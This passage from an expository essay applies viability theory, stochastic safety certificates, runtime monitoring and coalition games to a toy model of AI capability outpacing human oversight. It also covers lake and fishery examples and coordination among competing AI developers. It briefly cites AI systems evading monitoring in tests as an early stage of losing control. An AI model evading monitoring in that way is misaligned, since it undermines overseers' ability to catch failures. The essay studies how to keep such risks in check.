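At r = 2, a society can withstand a push of 0.25 at g = 2, 0.1 at g = 5, and none at g = 6. Experts who disagree about the likely push can still agree on these numbers, and policymakers can see how much protection they lose by waiting.

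The range should also reflect how long a disturbance can last. A permanent disturbance of 0.2 is fatal at g = 5 and r = 2, but if it lasts only for the first year, the gap peaks at 9.74. If it lasts only for the fourth year, the gap peaks at 9.14, because the extra growth has less time to add to the gap. An analyst who can justify a limit on the total disturbance can therefore certify more states, though the model must then track how much of that total remains. Assigning probabilities to disturbances also avoids assuming the worst every year.

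The acceptable set may be uncertain too. Krivan (1991) studied viability problems in which neither the limits nor the dynamics are known exactly, as is common in biology and economics. If the critical gap could be as low as 8 and the push as high as 0.2, the highest safe gap at r = 2 falls to 1.3. Uncertainty about the critical gap alone would leave the highest safe gap at 4, and uncertainty about the push alone would leave it at 3.3.

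### What learning can recover

A society can narrow the range by watching what happens. Suppose a society starts at g = 3 and r = 2 and knows only that the push is at most 0.4, which puts the society far outside the guaranteed set. It brakes fully for a year and sees growth fall to 1.6, which means the push averaged 0.1. The gap is now 4.8. If the push is constant, the highest safe gap at this growth rate is 6.8, so the society is safe and can brake a little less.

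It was safe all along, and the year of braking only showed this. The conclusion also depends on the push being constant. If the push could still jump to 0.4 next year, the highest safe gap would be −2.8, and a mild first year would be weak evidence of safety. Learning helps most with quantities that are fixed but unknown, such as the strength of the brakes, and least with conditions that can change without warning.

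A society may also learn too late that the push is larger than it assumed. At g = 3.3 and r = 2, a society is only just safe if the push never exceeds 0.2. If the first year of full braking shows a steady push of 0.3, the gap will peak at about 13.3 even though the society is already braking as hard as it can.

The method of Eisele and colleagues, described earlier, avoids states where its learned model's predictions are still uncertain. This does not protect against a change in how the system behaves in a familiar state, because the model's estimated uncertainty there will be low even though its predictions are now wrong.

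### Mechanisms outside every range

Something like this has happened to Lake Bourget. The study's parameter values come from research published in 2018, and a year later the quagga mussel, an invasive species from the region of the Black and Caspian Seas, was found in the lake. According to Frossard, Levallois and colleagues (2025), in *La Chimie verte comme moyen de lutte contre la moule quagga*, these mussels filter plankton out of the water and lock up phosphorus, which favours life on the lake bed over plankton and open-water fish. The study's equations have no term for mussels, and neither do the models of the four imaginary committee members, so even a consensus among all four would have left them out.

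*Benthic Invaders Control the Phosphorus Cycle in the World's Largest Freshwater Ecosystem* (2021) found that the mussel population now regulates how much phosphorus is available in the North American Great Lakes, and that inflow from outside plays a smaller role. In the Lake Bourget model, inflow is the only control. If mussels came to regulate phosphorus in Lake Bourget too, farmers could follow the agreed policy exactly and have much less influence on the lake than the model predicts.

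The mussels might still make the phosphorus limit easier to meet. Karatayev, Karatayev and colleagues (2026), in *Larger lakes are hit harder and longer by Dreissena invasion*, found that total phosphorus fell significantly in 11 of 15 lakes after quagga mussels or the related zebra mussels invaded. Plankton also declined in most of the lakes studied, which did not include Lake Bourget. A lake can therefore meet a phosphorus limit while its food web changes drastically. The acceptable set would then be missing a variable, and allowing for a range of disturbances, however wide, can't correct that.

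A limit of 0.2 on the push w in the gap model covers any cause that speeds up growth by no more than that, including causes analysts didn't foresee. It doesn't cover a larger push, a new kind of harm that leaves the gap g below 10, or a breakthrough that raises the gap by one unit overnight, since w changes only the growth rate. Widening the range helps only up to a point, because a range that allows for complete failure of the brakes, W = 0.5, already excludes every society with a growing gap.

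Every guarantee therefore needs a stated range of permitted pushes, and somebody has to keep checking whether events stay within it. If growth falls more slowly than it could under any permitted push, the proof no longer applies, even if the gap is still small. A society that keeps some distance from the edge of its guaranteed set has more time to find out why.

### When the set is empty

Marín and Chaudhary call an acceptable set with no survivable states a repeller, a term from Aubin's theory. In that case, Alvarez and colleagues suggest going back to negotiation, where the options are to relax the limits, find stronger controls or change the dynamics. Which of these works depends on why no states are survivable.

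If the push in the gap model can reach 0.6, which is more than the brakes can offset, the gap eventually passes any limit. Relaxing the limit therefore delays the failure but cannot make any state safe forever. A society that starts at g = 0 and r = 0 and brakes fully can keep the gap below 10 for at least 14 years and below 20 for at least 20 years. In the lake study, by contrast, raising a limit that was too strict could solve the problem, because phosphorus levels off if the inflow is low enough.

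Doubling the braking strength to 1 would make the society safe at r = 2 for gaps of up to 5. But new controls take time to develop. In July 2024, Frossard and colleagues began work on chemicals that might lure mussel larvae away from places such as water intakes. By October 2025 they had tried more than 50 procedures for breeding and rearing the larvae, and none had produced larvae they could use to test the chemicals. A society facing a push of 0.6 would have to develop stronger brakes within the extra time that full braking provides.

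Changing the dynamics means removing the source of the trouble instead of resisting it. An agreement that reduced the largest possible push from 0.6 to 0.2 would raise the highest safe gap at r = 2 to 3.3 with the original brakes. Alvarez and colleagues consider this the hardest option for a lake, since it means altering the lake itself.

Research can also make the set non-empty by ruling out the worst models. Evidence that the push can't exceed 0.2 has the same effect on the calculation as an agreement that keeps it at or below 0.2. A committee can also get this result by persuading its most pessimistic member to give in, but that would be falsely reassuring because nobody would have learned anything about the real push.

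## Allowing for chance over long periods

An analyst who sets a range for the push w has to plan for every value inside it and none outside it. Probabilities allow finer distinctions, since a society might accept a one-in-a-million risk that it cannot rule out. Over unlimited time, though, small risks accumulate, often to certainty.

### Why a constant risk ends in failure

Suppose that in every year, whatever has happened so far and whatever policy does, the chance of leaving the acceptable set is at least p, a fixed positive number. The chance of surviving the first year is then at most 1 − p. However the first year went, the chance of surviving the second is again at most 1 − p, so the chance of surviving both is at most (1 − p)². The chance of surviving n years is at most

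(1 − p)ⁿ,

which falls to zero as n grows. Society therefore leaves the set sooner or later with probability 1.

The argument doesn't require the years to be independent, and it also holds for centuries. Good policy can lower the risk to p, which delays the exit, possibly for a very long time, but can't prevent it. The exit can be avoided only if the lowest achievable risk approaches zero, either over time or in some states that society can reach.

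### How fast the risk has to fall

A falling risk may not be enough either. In the table, the second society's yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by 3% of its value each year. The third society's risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on.

| Yearly risk | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
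| 1%, falling by 3% a year | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 0% |

If no single year is certain to bring disaster, the probability of surviving forever is positive exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total. If the risk in a given year is p, the chance of surviving that year is 1 − p, which is at most e^(−p). The chance of surviving forever is therefore at most e^(−total risk), which is zero if the total is infinite. If the total is finite, the risks from some year onwards add up to less than 1, so a society that reaches that year has a positive chance of never failing. The second society's risks add up to about 0.33, while the third society's total grows without limit, though extremely slowly.

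The last column is a poor guide to which society is safer. The third society is certain to fail eventually, but for more than 100 trillion years it is more likely than the second to have survived.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same arithmetic to define *existential security*, a condition in which the risk to humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. In his example, quoted in Michael Aird's post *What is existential security*, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average if the risk stayed at 1% per century. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a 90.5% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord therefore proposes a "risk budget" for the whole future, which each generation should use sparingly. Aird adds that a constant risk can be acceptable if it is tiny and the future is finite. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion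 a year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

Whether the risk will fall is a factual question. Many people who think it is high today also accept the *time of perils* hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, the next few centuries are dangerous, but the risk will drop to a very low level if humanity survives them. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this in *High risk, low reward*. He calculates that the usual case for making it a higher priority to reduce these risks than to do almost anything else works only if a strong form of the hypothesis is true.

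If the risk stays at 20% per century forever, the expected future is worth only four times as much as one century, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, the same cut is worth 16 centuries. If the drop comes after 50 centuries instead, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving that long.

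Ord gives several reasons to expect the risk to fall. Good institutions can reduce it for many centuries at once, and the supply of dangerous new technologies may run out. He also hopes that humanity will become wiser and more patient. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how greater wisdom would reduce the risk by a large factor. He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. But in the model, the danger comes from consumption, while most people worried about extinction blame technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally.

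Thorstad's objections weaken the case for expecting safety, but they don't show that the risk will stay high. He also sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils by managing the other dangers. For a society that hopes to control AI, that argument is circular unless controlling AI becomes safer over time.

### A safe place to reach

The gap model shows what a falling risk might look like. Suppose growth has stopped, but luck still raises the gap by one unit in a bad year and lowers it by one in a good year. Policy can hold the chance of a bad year to 40%, and the limit is still 10.

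Suppose first that oversight can catch up with AI but never get ahead, so the gap never falls below zero. Eleven bad years in a row then push it past the limit from any starting point. The chance of this in any eleven-year period is 0.4¹¹, or about one in 24,000, so the gap is certain to pass the limit eventually. Starting from g = 5, this takes about 1,150 years on average.

If oversight can build up a lead of any size, the same society has a 91% chance of never passing the limit. Its gap tends to fall, and the further it falls, the longer the run of bad years needed to pass the limit, so no fixed p applies to every state. But if good and bad years are equally likely, exit is certain even with no cap on the lead. In the original gap model, a society could stop the gap at 9 and hold it there forever. With chance included, holding the gap steady on average isn't enough, and policy has to keep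 pushing it down.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that in a closed, bounded acceptable set, the best chance of surviving for ever that any state offers is either 0 or 1. They assume that the dynamics are continuous and that shocks are independent and come from a closed, bounded range. Call the best chance m, and suppose it is positive. In a state that offers m, the chance of survival is the average of the chances in the possible next states. None of those can be higher than m, so with probability 1 the next state also offers m. The system therefore stays for ever among states that offer m. These states are all acceptable, because m is positive, so m must be 1.

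From the best state in a bounded set, the system is therefore either certain to stay in the set forever or certain to leave eventually. If it is certain to stay, the set contains a region that no shock in the range can push the system out of, much like the guaranteed survivable set. If a society's acceptable set has no such region, asking for only a small chance of permanent survival does not help. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) gives a version of this result for systems with controls. If the acceptable set contains no region in which some policy can hold the system with certainty, the system eventually leaves the set under every policy.

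Engineers often model noise with a bell curve, which puts no limit on the size of a shock. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) calls it trivial that a system with such noise will eventually enter any unsafe region. This is true if the acceptable set is bounded, but a society whose lead keeps growing on average could avoid this even though shocks have no size limit.

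The theorem also suggests a way to prove long-run safety. Wu and colleagues first compute a region that the system can never leave once inside, and then bound the risk that it fails before getting there. A finite number of observed shocks can support a claim about a limited period before the system reaches the region, but not directly a claim about all future time. The guarantee that the system stays in the region relies instead on knowing the range of possible shocks.

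In a test with six variables, the permanently safe region covered 6.5% of the acceptable set. Including states from which the system had at least an 80% chance of surviving forever raised this to 19.1%, and lowering the threshold to 50% raised it to 72.5%. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) similarly replaces an intractable condition on the infinite future with a finite one, using an invariant set and a backup policy. Both methods follow the logic of the time of perils and require proof that the safe region exists.

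### A finite horizon and a required probability

If no such region exists, a society can still ask for a high chance of lasting a long time. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, replace "for ever" with a final date T, and certainty with a required probability β. The *stochastic viability kernel* is then

Viab(β, T) = { x₀ : some rule for the controls keeps x(t) in K from time 0 to T with probability at least β }.

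To compute it, they work backwards from T. Let V(t, x) be the best achievable chance of staying in K from time t to T, starting from state x. At time T it is 1 inside K and 0 outside. At earlier times it is 0 outside K, and inside K it is

V(t, x) = max over u of the average of V(t + 1, next state).

The kernel contains every state whose value at time 0 is at least β, and the maximizing controls form the best policy. If there are countably many possible sequences of shocks, each with positive probability, setting β = 1 restores the requirement to survive them all.

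The table applies this to the society that can limit the chance of a bad year to 40% and whose oversight can get ahead of AI.

| Required chance of staying within the limit | Highest starting gap for 10 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 5 |
| 99% | 4 | −1 |
| 99.9% | 2 | −7 |
| 100% | 0 | None |

Over ten years the gap can rise by at most ten units, so safety can be guaranteed. Over unlimited time, each further tenfold increase in safety requires giving up about six units of gap. Someone has to choose both β and T, and T also determines how much protection later generations get.

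Doyen and De Lara illustrate how risk builds up with a state that must stay at −1, 0 or 1. Each period, the controller has to move it up or down by one, and a shock may then move it one further step, with a 1% chance of going up and a 1% chance of going down. They calculate that a state starting at 0 has at best about a 67% chance of staying within these limits for 40 periods. But their calculation assumes that the state usually stays at 0, when the controller always has to move it from there to −1 or 1. The controller can safely move it back the next period, so the state is at risk only about every other period. The correct figure is therefore about 82%, which still leaves a substantial risk of about 18% from shocks that are individually rare.

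A policy that renews a short-term guarantee every year can look much safer than it is. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), Wang, Deng and colleagues present a controller that keeps the expected chance of safety over the next T steps above a chosen level at every step. They tested it on keeping a simulated car in its lane on slippery roads. A car that leaves its lane and returns counts as safe again, so the guarantee does not limit the chance of ever leaving. Suppose a car has a 0.1% chance of leaving its lane each second and always returns at once. It has a 99% chance of staying in its lane over any ten seconds but a 63% chance of leaving at least once in 1,000 seconds, and only the second figure matters for an irreversible disaster.

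### Supermartingale certificates

The backward calculation needs a grid of states, so it suffers from the same explosion in size as the methods for systems without chance. A *supermartingale certificate*, the counterpart of a barrier certificate for systems with chance, avoids this. It is a function M of the state with three properties:

- M is never negative
- M is at least 1 in every failed state
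- from every state that has not failed, the average of M one step later is no higher than M now.

The chance of ever failing is then at most the starting value of M. If we hold M fixed from the first failure onward, its average never exceeds the starting value. By any given year, M is at least 1 on the paths that have failed and at least 0 on the rest, so its average is at least the chance of having failed. That chance is therefore at most the starting value of M, and because this bound is the same for every year, it holds for all time. This result is Ville's inequality, and *SCARCE* (2026) gives essentially the same proof in formal terms.

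For the society with a 40% chance of a bad year, one certificate is

M = (2/3)^(11 − g).

M equals 1 when the gap g reaches 11, the first value above the limit. A bad year multiplies M by 1.5 and a good year multiplies it by 2/3, so the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1. At g = 5, M is 0.088, which gives the 91% chance of permanent survival (1 − 0.088).

A function whose average may rise slightly is often easier to find than one whose average never rises. If the average of such a function M may rise by up to c a year, the chance of failing within T years is at most M₀ + cT, where M₀ is the starting value of M. With M₀ = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the bound is 0.11 after 100 years. After 990 years it reaches 1, so the certificate can no longer show that the society is safe, though it might be. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) studies a related family of certificates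 for a finite horizon and shows how they bound the exact result of the backward calculation.

Small errors in the model matter much more over unlimited time. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) points out that a bound on the error in one step does not generally give a bound on the error over an infinite horizon. If an analyst takes the yearly risk to be zero and it is actually 0.01%, the forecast for the next decade is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the forecast for all time is certain survival when the truth is certain failure. In the example above, if the true chance of a bad year is 45% instead of 40%, the risk of ever passing the limit from g = 5 rises from 8.8% to 30%.

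A society could watch for such errors. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents software that tests a certificate while the system is running. The software tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets at each step that M will rise by more than the certificate allows. While the certificate holds, no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being false. The software detected violations in a range of simulated systems.

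With one observation a year, such an alarm could come too late. In the gap example, a natural bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 in a bad year and by 2/3 in a good one. Starting from g = 5, wealth passes the alarm threshold of 20 once there have been eight more bad years than good ones, but six more are enough to break the limit. Accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm lowers the threshold to 5, which wealth passes when the gap reaches 9. This seems worthwhile, since false alarms do much less harm than an irreversible failure. More frequent measurements would help too.

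### A guarantee of certainty that failed

In systems without chance, the state stays inside the safe set if a control barrier function h satisfies h′ ≥ −h. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended this to systems with continuous random noise by requiring only that the *average* rate of change of h be at least −h. It claimed that the system would then stay safe for all time with probability 1. Several later papers relied on this claim.

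*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes this guarantee with Brownian motion, the continuous version of a walk with equal chances of moving up and down. Let x be the position, x ≥ 0 the safe set, and h = x. The average rate of change is zero, which is more than −x whenever x is positive, so the condition holds. But the path is certain to go below zero eventually. If it starts at 1 and a year's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the chance of this happening is 32% within a year and 92% within a century.

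The flawed proof picked a level of h and divided time at the moments when h crossed it. It proved the claim for each interval in turn and concluded that the claim held for all time. But a Brownian path crosses a level infinitely often immediately after first reaching it. In their example, So and colleagues show that all these crossing times coincide. The proof therefore covers infinitely many intervals of zero length and never gets past that instant.

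They also give a condition that does work. Near the edge, the average push back towards safety must be at least about σ²/h, where σ is the strength of the noise in h. With σ = 1, that means a push of 10 units a year at a distance of 0.1, and 100 at a distance of 0.01. A push that grows only like 1/√h also grows without limit near the edge, but if the noise stays constant, the system still has a positive chance of reaching it.

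No government has unlimited power to intervene, so a society can get this kind of certainty only if the noise shrinks to zero near the edge of the survivable set. That seems unlikely for AI, because a society close to losing control would probably be less predictable than usual. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) also proposes a version that estimates the probability of staying safe instead of guaranteeing it, which is a more realistic goal for a society.

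### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

All these methods need probabilities, but there are no past cases of human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI from which to estimate them. A long period without a catastrophe still provides some evidence. If the yearly risk were r, the chance of n years without a catastrophe would be (1 − r)ⁿ, and an analyst can reject values of r that make this chance less than 5%. By this test, ten years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above 26%, and ruling out risks above 0.1% a year takes about 3,000 years.

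Humanity has a record of that length for natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. In *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute interview, Ord argues that 2,000 centuries of survival put the natural risk below about one in 1,000 per century. He adds that nuclear weapons and other new technologies have raised the risk well above this level, so the record doesn't cover them. Any society that looks back at its history will also find that it has survived so far, however lucky it was.

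Another approach is to divide a catastrophe into stages, some of which have already happened. In the gap example, a society at g = −7 would pass the limit only after 18 stages, each a rise of one unit to a new high. Each stage has a two-thirds chance of being completed, so the chance of completing all 18 is about 0.07%. Researchers could estimate the early stages from fairly common setbacks, such as AI systems that evade monitoring in tests. But errors multiply across stages, so if they put each stage at 60% instead of 67%, the final estimate would be nearly seven times too low. They would also have to assume that the last stages resemble the first, although people may respond better in a crisis, or control may break down much faster.

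Extrapolating from small shocks to large ones has a similar weakness. Suppose shocks of at least one unit occur in 10% of years and shocks of at least two units in 2.5%. Two different curves fit these figures. In the first, the probability falls by a factor of four for each extra unit, and in the second, it falls in inverse proportion to the square of the size. The annual probability of a shock of at least ten units is about one in 2.6 million under the first curve and one in 1,000 under the second. Even a century of data on small shocks would provide little evidence about which curve is right.

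That leaves expert judgement. Thorstad cites a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where participants gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, and Ord, who put the chance of existential catastrophe by the same date at one in six. Such forecasters can be tested on smaller, more frequent events, but nobody can check how accurate they are on events of this kind. Using a worst-case range doesn't avoid the problem, because an analyst who limits shocks to nine units in effect assigns zero probability to a ten-unit shock.

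## Dividing control among many actors

So far, a single policy has chosen the control u in the gap model. In a real society, competing companies and governments would each hold part of that control, and some might push the wrong way. What a group can guarantee depends on how much of the control it holds and what everyone else does.

### Five developers

Suppose five equal developers each control a fifth of the total:

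r′ = u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅, with each uᵢ between −0.1 and 0.1.

If all five brake fully, growth falls by 0.5 a year, as before. Each developer who accelerates instead removes 0.1 of braking and adds 0.1 of push, so net braking falls by 0.2. If growth starts at r and falls by b a year, the gap rises by r²/(2b) before growth stops. The table shows the highest starting gap from which each group can keep the world inside the survivable set when r = 2.

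| Developers who brake | The others accelerate | The others stay neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 3 | −10 | 3.3 |
| 2 | None | 0 |

If only two actors brake and three accelerate, growth speeds up by 0.1 a year. The survivable set is then empty, as it was when the push w could exceed the brakes.

The first developer to defect lowers the highest safe gap by 2.7 units and the second lowers it by another 13.3, so a group that plans for only one defector may be badly unprepared for two.

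The outcome depends on each developer's share of the control, not on the number of developers. Suppose one developer can change r′ by 0.3 and the other four by 0.05 each. If the large one accelerates, the four small ones can't keep the world inside the survivable set from any starting state. The large one can stop growth even if all four oppose it, although at r = 2 it needs oversight to start ten units ahead. A group needs more than half of the total control to stop growth when everyone else opposes it.

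### Adversaries, partners and information

The column in which the others accelerate treats them as adversaries. This cautious choice gives a guaranteed survivable set, but it can exclude states that cooperation would save. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) shows that, for linear systems, treating one part of the system as a worst-case disturbance to another always produces a set inside the true viability kernel.

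Other actors may have goals of their own. Aubin's *Victory and Defeat in Differential Games* (1988) studies two players who act on the same system under different constraints. A situation is *playable* if some pair of controls satisfies both players' constraints for ever. In some situations, either player's constraints can be met for ever, but not both players' at once. For example, suppose one developer needs the gap to stay below 10, and another needs growth of at least 0.5 a year to satisfy its investors. At g = 5 and r = 2, either could get what it needs if the other helped. But, as shown earlier, these two limits can't both hold for ever, so even if the developers cooperate, one of them has to accept a different constraint.

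In a playable situation, the players may cooperate or compete. Aubin gives decision rules for both cases, and each rule selects only from choices that keep the situation playable. Developers could therefore compete hard within safe limits, provided they all respected them.

What each actor knows can also matter. *A Differential Game with One Target and Two Players* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) describes a game in which Ursula tries to drive a system out of the acceptable set and Victor tries to keep it in. Suppose Victor "has a spy", so he knows Ursula's current and past actions but not her future ones. The states from which he can win then form the *discriminating kernel*, the largest closed set in which he always has a reply that stops the system from leaving.

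*Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target* (Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1994) describes a version of Saint-Pierre's deletion algorithm that a computer can use to find this set. Each round deletes every state where Ursula has a move after which Victor cannot reach a state not yet deleted. With yearly steps, the algorithm gives a limit of 2.3 at r = 2 for four braking developers against one who accelerates. The exact limit is 3.3, and the difference is the time-step error described earlier.

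Under *Isaacs' condition*, neither player gains an immediate advantage from seeing the other's current move. Cardaliaguet proves that exactly one player can then win from each acceptable state, either Victor by keeping the system in the set for ever or Ursula by forcing it out within a limited time. If Ursula has the spy instead, Victor can still keep the system as close to his winning set as he likes for any finite period.

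The gap model satisfies Isaacs' condition because the developers' contributions are added together. The earlier example of a regulator with one inspection team and two labs does not satisfy it.

A defender who knows a rival's future plans can keep a system safe in some cases where seeing only the rival's actions so far would not be enough. In *A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, 1994), Victor has to keep a point between −1 and 1, while Ursula tries to push it out. Victor has most of the influence early on, and Ursula has most of it later, when the system also tends to push the point outwards. If Victor knows her entire rule in advance, he can put the point where that rule will happen to keep it inside. If he knows only her past and present actions, no starting state is safe, because she can wait until he has lost his influence and then push the point whichever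 way leads out.

This example requires Ursula's rule to respond continuously to the state. If her rule is allowed to jump suddenly, advance knowledge no longer enlarges Victor's winning set. Still, a group of developers that leads today but expects to lose its lead is in a similar position to Victor. It would probably gain more from a rival's binding commitment about future conduct than from monitoring alone.

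### Coalitions in a fishery

Doyen and Pereau (2012), in *Sustainable coalitions in the commons*, study which groups of fishers can keep a shared stock viable whatever the rest do. An earlier working paper with the same title, by Doyen and Pereau (2009), gives the model and proofs. Each year the fishers take a catch h from the stock x, and the remaining fish reproduce:

x(t + 1) = f(x(t) − h(t)).

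Fisher i chooses an effort eᵢ, which is the fraction of the stock it catches. The efforts can add up to at most 1. If fish sell at price p and a unit of effort costs cᵢ, the fisher's profit is

eᵢ(px − cᵢ).

Fishing is therefore profitable only when the stock exceeds cᵢ/p. Fisher 1 has the lowest cost, fisher 2 the next lowest, and so on. A coalition must earn a positive total profit every year. Outsiders don't plan ahead and may choose any effort that doesn't lose them money, including one that takes every remaining fish.

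Suppose the price is 1 and three fishers have costs of 10, 20 and 30. The theorem then gives these results:

| Coalition | Stocks it can keep viable |
|---|---|
| All three | Above 10 |
| Fishers 1 and 2 | Between 10 and 30 |
| Fisher 1 alone | Between 10 and 20 |
| Fishers 1 and 3 | Between 10 and 20 |
| Any coalition without fisher 1 | None |

Fisher 1 is a *veto player*. If the others form a coalition without it, fisher 1 can profitably empty the sea at any stock where they could make money. Fisher 3 adds nothing to a coalition with fisher 1, because the two of them still can't stop fisher 2 once the stock reaches 20.

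A small coalition protects the fishery by keeping the stock too low to attract outsiders. Suppose the remaining fish multiply by 1.5 each year and the stock is 15. Fisher 1 has to catch more than 1.67 units to keep the stock below 20, the level at which fisher 2 can profitably enter, and less than 8.33 units to keep it above 10. AI developers who wanted to restrain outsiders might likewise try to make frontier development unprofitable for them, for example by controlling the supply of chips.

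Doyen and Pereau measure each fisher's importance by its *Shapley value*, the average of what that fisher adds to the coalition over every order in which the fishers could join. At a stock of 15, fisher 1 gets all the credit. At 25, fishers 1 and 2 get half each, and above 30 all three get a third each. The coalition has to include more fishers as the stock grows, because more of them are then tempted to fish.

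The 2012 paper suggests that the coalition of everyone is stable when the stock is large. The theorem shows that this coalition is necessary, not that it is stable. The most important members also have the most power to wreck the agreement, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they would want to.

### What the members would choose

Suppose the stock in the three-fisher example is 40. Fishers 1, 2 and 3 could make an immediate profit of 30, 20 or 10 by taking everything. If fisher 1 instead catches a third of the stock each year, the stock stays at 40 and the coalition earns 10 a year, which it could divide into 5, 3.33 and 1.67. Each fisher would then need six years to earn as much as it could have made by taking everything at once. A fisher that expects the deal to last much longer than that has a good reason to keep to it, but one that faces bankruptcy next year doesn't.

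A viability calculation shows only that the coalition could preserve the stock if its members acted as a single agent. It leaves out the payments, patience and trust that such coordination may require.

The developers in the gap model may also be tempted to leave the braking to others. At g = 3 and r = 2, any four of them can save the society even if the fifth accelerates. Each may accelerate and let the other four brake, but if two accelerate, the remaining three can't save the society. At g = 5, four can't succeed against one who accelerates, so nobody can safely leave the braking to the rest. Distrust then becomes the main danger, because a developer who expects a rival to accelerate has little reason to make a sacrifice that won't prevent disaster.

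Agreements can change these incentives through shared profits, access to computing power or penalties for cheating. Suppose a developer gains 10 by accelerating in violation of an agreement, and inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching the violation. If the developer keeps the gain even when caught, the penalty must exceed 40 to make cheating unprofitable on average. Realistic penalties might not deter a developer that expects to dominate the whole industry.

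Inspectors who find a violation quickly can also limit the damage directly. The table gives the highest initial gap that the five can save at r = 2, assuming that developers who accelerate in secret brake fully as soon as inspectors catch them.

| Time until discovery | One developer accelerates | Two developers accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 2 years | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Never | 3.3 | −10 |

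If two developers cheat, discovering it after a year is worth more than 14 units of gap, but only if someone can then make them brake. If one developer cheats for a year and the others can then only force it to stay neutral, the limit is 4.5 instead of 5.3.

Inspectors have to measure each developer's own contribution, because different combinations of behavior can produce the same total growth rate. If growth falls by 0.3 a year instead of 0.5, one developer may be accelerating, or two may be neither braking nor accelerating. Measuring each contribution requires access to information that companies normally keep secret. METR's assessment of Anthropic, described earlier, shows how hard this can be even when a company agrees to an outside review.

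### Proofs built from parts

Even developers who want to cooperate may be unwilling to share every detail of their systems. Ideally, each would prove something about its own system, and the group would combine the proofs. *Assume-guarantee reasoning*, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli developed for checking software and hardware, makes this possible. Each component comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs.

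Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give general rules for combining such proofs. Each component has to meet two conditions:

- if its state is safe and its input satisfies the assumption, its next state is safe
- if its state is safe, its output satisfies the guarantee.

Someone then has to check that the components' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply both every component's assumption and whatever the group wants to guarantee about the whole system.

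Suppose the gap is the sum of five developers' contributions. Each year, a developer's contribution becomes at most 1 from its own research, plus half the average contribution of the other four, whose work it copies. Each developer assumes that this average is at most 2 and guarantees that its own contribution will be at most 2, because 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. If all five start at or below 2, the total gap never exceeds 10.

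Each developer relies on the others, but each promise about next year depends only on this year's contributions. The proof can therefore proceed one year at a time from a safe start, which avoids circular reasoning.

One broken promise can invalidate all the others. If one developer reaches 6, the other four face an average of 3, and each may rise to 2.5 the next year without doing more research of its own. If the first developer stays at 6, the total gap is then 16.

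Capucci and Myers also prove that a certificate for a simpler model carries over to a detailed one, provided the simpler model faithfully reproduces the detailed one's behaviour. Analysts could therefore sometimes certify a model of total capability without modelling every project. The rules cover systems that involve chance and systems that change continuously, but Capucci and Myers leave practical software for future work.

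Robot teams divide a safety condition in a similar way. Let h be a barrier function for the distance between robots i and j. Its condition has one term for each robot's motion:

(∂h/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ′ + (∂h/∂xⱼ) · xⱼ′ ≥ −α(h).

Robot i controls only the first term, so in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) it has to predict the second. *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2021) instead gives each robot its own condition, chosen so that together the conditions imply the central one. No robot then needs information about how all the others work, but each depends on the others to meet their conditions.

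In the gap model at r = 2 and g = 5, the barrier condition described earlier requires total braking of at least 0.25. If five developers share this equally, each must brake at 0.05, half its full strength. If one accelerates at 0.1 instead, the other four can still meet the condition for the moment by braking at 0.0875 each. They can't keep meeting it, because four developers can save the society from one persistent defector only if the gap is at most 3.3.

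Multi-robot control methods differ in how much each robot must assume about the others. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016) allow for robots with different acceleration limits and let each one estimate its neighbours' unknown dynamics. They tested the method on four real robots of two types. The controller in *Guaranteed obstacle avoidance for multi-robot operations with limited actuation*, by Chen, Singletary and Ames, needs no communication between robots, although simple broadcasts improve its performance.

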